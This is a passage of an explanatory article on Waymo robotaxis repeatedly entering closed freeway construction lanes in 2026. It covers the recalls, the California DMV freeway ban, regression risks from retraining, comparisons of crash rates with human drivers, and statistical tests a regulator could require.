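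The calculation assumes that the tests are varied enough to represent real closures. Suppose that 5% of real closures have a layout missing from the tests, such as cones that traffic has knocked out of line, and that the car enters 10% of those. It then enters 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of all closures, five times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. The simulator also has to produce realistic sensor data, because if it gives the planner a perfect list of cones, it tests only the planner and not the perception system.

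In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from the area of Arizona where Waymo operated, then simulated their software in place of a human driver. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe.

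This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, such as running a red light while drunk, which a robotaxi won't do, but it is poor evidence about mistakes peculiar to the software. Records of human crashes from before robotaxis wouldn't include one car after another misreading the same row of cones.

### How a repair can break something else

After a robotaxi drives into a closed lane, engineers might repair the recognition failure in five steps. They search the fleet's recordings for similar closures, including ones the cars handled well, and annotators label the cones, signs and closed lanes. The engineers retrain the network with these examples added. They test the new version on the original scene and on a large library of older scenes to check that nothing has got worse. Finally, they install it in a few cars, watch the results, and then update the rest.

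The fourth step is harder than it sounds, because retraining can alter any output. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an example a negative flip if the old network got it right and the new one gets it wrong. An improved average can hide these flips. Here are invented results for 1,000 closures:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 935 | 15 |
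| Old version wrong | 35 | 15 |

The cars will now recognise 970 closures instead of 950, but they will get 15 wrong that they used to get right. Passengers and road crews may have come to rely on the cars' behaviour at those 15 places.

D'Amour and colleagues' experiment suggests how large the effect could be. Two of the smaller image classifiers, identical except for the random seed, disagreed on 16% of ordinary images. They were about equally accurate, so replacing one with the other must produce about as many negative flips as positive ones. Negative flips can therefore make up at most about half of the disagreements, or 8% of all images. The maximum is about 3% for the larger pretrained network. The real figures are lower, because both networks are wrong in some disagreements, but even 1% would be a lot of scenes for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

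Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one had got right. Using a group of networks as the reference reduced them further. Developers can also refuse to release a version that fails any scene on a protected list. Neither method can rule out negative flips in scenes outside the data, and these go undetected until a car encounters such a scene.

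Proving that a repair worked may also take a long time. Suppose that before the repair, cars wrongly entered a closed lane twice per million freeway miles. If they then drive a million miles without doing so, the upper limit on the rate is still 3 per million, so the repair could even have made things worse. The fleet needs 1.5 million miles without a wrong entry to show that the repair did no harm, and 15 million to show a tenfold improvement.

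### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's first recall over freeway construction came in June 2026 and covered 3,871 cars. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed the adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction.

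Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

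The failures came back in the autumn. According to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report, Waymo told NHTSA of 11 incidents since 1 October in which its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrowed its approved area of operation that day to reduce exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes coned off for construction.

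California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service across the country.

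On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Each covers 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of November. The other concerns police hand signals.

### Is it the same failure?

In both May and November, cars drove past cones into freeway lanes closed for construction, after a repair that Waymo had designed to prevent this. Waymo has called the recent episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description fits badly, because there were eleven in 40 days, three of them at a single closure.

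It is less certain that the cause is the same. In June, Waymo told NHTSA that its software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a phrase about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes and attributes it to the DMV, but the article's link leads to Waymo's November recall filing. If the words are Waymo's, recognition was at least part of the problem again. They don't show whether the June repair was too narrow, a later update undid some of it, or the cars met a kind of closure that nobody had tested.

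A recognition failure means that the car does not know the lane is closed. A prioritisation failure means that it has some evidence of the closure and gives something else more weight. The two can combine, which may be why Waymo wrote "and/or". Suppose the planner gives entering a closed lane a cost of 20 and passing close to debris in the open lane a cost of 10. If the software is only 40% sure that the lane is closed, the expected cost of entering it is

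0.4 × 20 = 8,

and the car swerves through the cones to avoid the debris. Engineers could raise the cost to 30, for an expected cost of 12, or improve recognition until the software is 80% sure, for an expected cost of 16. Either change keeps this car in the open lane. But with a higher cost, a car might also refuse to enter a closed lane when a police officer waves it in.

Waymo's other recalls of the past year show how differently a car can fail after detecting what matters:

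| Recall | What the car registered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | The bus, for which it was stopped or stopping | Moved on before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | A lane that might be impassable | On faster roads, slowed without stopping |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | In Phoenix, not the closure signs; in the Bay Area, unclear | Entered at speed |
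| Police hand signals, November 2026 | The officer's signal to stop | Moved off after losing sight of the officer |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025) and 26E026 (2026). Better recognition of flooded lanes would not have helped a car that had already detected one and kept going.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May. An officer signalled a robotaxi to stop at a junction, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. This failure has more in common with Tempe, where the software also dropped information it still needed, than with the closed lanes. Waymo finished installing the update for this failure on 6 November, before filing the recall.

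The school-bus repair is now also in doubt. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether it worked, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The repair did not end the problem, but the rate of violations per encounter with a bus may have fallen, because the period since the repair is much longer than the period before it. Comparing violations per 1,000 stopped buses before and after the repair would show whether it did.

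### Far fewer crashes than human drivers

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is fairly strong. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because the study contained only a few of these rare crashes. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% less frequent.

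In newer figures reported by Potter, Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury. Insurance claims provide a partial check on these figures because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars.

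Waymo has an interest in these numbers, and they depend partly on which human drivers are used for comparison. But only a very large flaw in the comparison could make an increase look like an 82% reduction. The more important limit is where the cars drove. The peer-reviewed study covers only miles driven before Waymo offered public freeway rides, so it cannot show that the cars are safer than people on a freeway, let alone beside a construction crew.

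Crash counts can also rise while the crash rate falls. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If miles had quadrupled, for example, three times as many crashes would mean a 25% lower rate.

### Why the average barely registers closed lanes

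None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Even if all 11 closed-lane entries had led to injury crashes, Waymo's rate would have stayed well below that of human drivers. Suppose the fleet drove 23 million miles in those 40 days, and that human drivers would have had 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 92 in total. With 82% fewer, Waymo would have had about 17. Adding 11 would have brought the total to 28, still 70% below the human figure.

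A robotaxi can therefore be much safer than a person on average and still repeatedly make a particular mistake that an attentive person would rarely make. It is safer in ordinary driving because it never gets tired or looks at a phone. Its failures occur in unusual situations that make up a tiny share of its miles, and they recur across the fleet because the cars run identical software.

The clean outcome of the 11 incidents is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each entry were an independent trial, no collisions in 11 would still be compatible with a collision chance of up to

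1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%

per entry. If the three cars on 5 November and the three on 9 November each count as one occasion, there were only seven, and the limit rises to 35%. The true figure is presumably much lower, since the cars can still detect people and machinery in a closed lane. But workers behind cones have reason to assume that no traffic is coming.

### What should a regulator do with both results?

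The average is the better guide to whether robotaxis should carry passengers, while recurring failures better show where and when the cars may drive. Banning them everywhere because of the closed lanes would send people back to human drivers, who injure others several times as often, according to Waymo's figures. California's order roughly follows this division, since it removed freeways from Waymo's permitted area but kept surface streets.

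There is no good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. Waymo's public service there was only a year old, with a pause in the middle, and human drivers already have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets. Waymo's defenders could object that the ban puts freeway passengers back into human-driven cars and that the incidents hurt nobody, but they would need such evidence to make this a strong objection. In addition, the people most at risk from this failure are road workers, who never chose to ride in a robotaxi and gain little from its good record elsewhere.

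The DMV says it will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Driving more freeway miles would produce this evidence slowly, because most of those miles have no closures. The department gained new enforcement tools when it updated its rules in April, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

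Counting closures would be more useful. If cars with human specialists behind the wheel approached 300 different closures, chosen before anyone knew how the software would respond, and would not have entered any of them, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1% per closure. That may not be good enough for a fleet of thousands, because at 1%, a fleet that passes 100 closures a night would enter about one a night on average. The DMV would therefore have reason to ask for 3,000 or more closures, most of them probably in simulation. It could also require Waymo to report every wrong entry, with or without a collision, and to repeat a sample of the tests after each software update.
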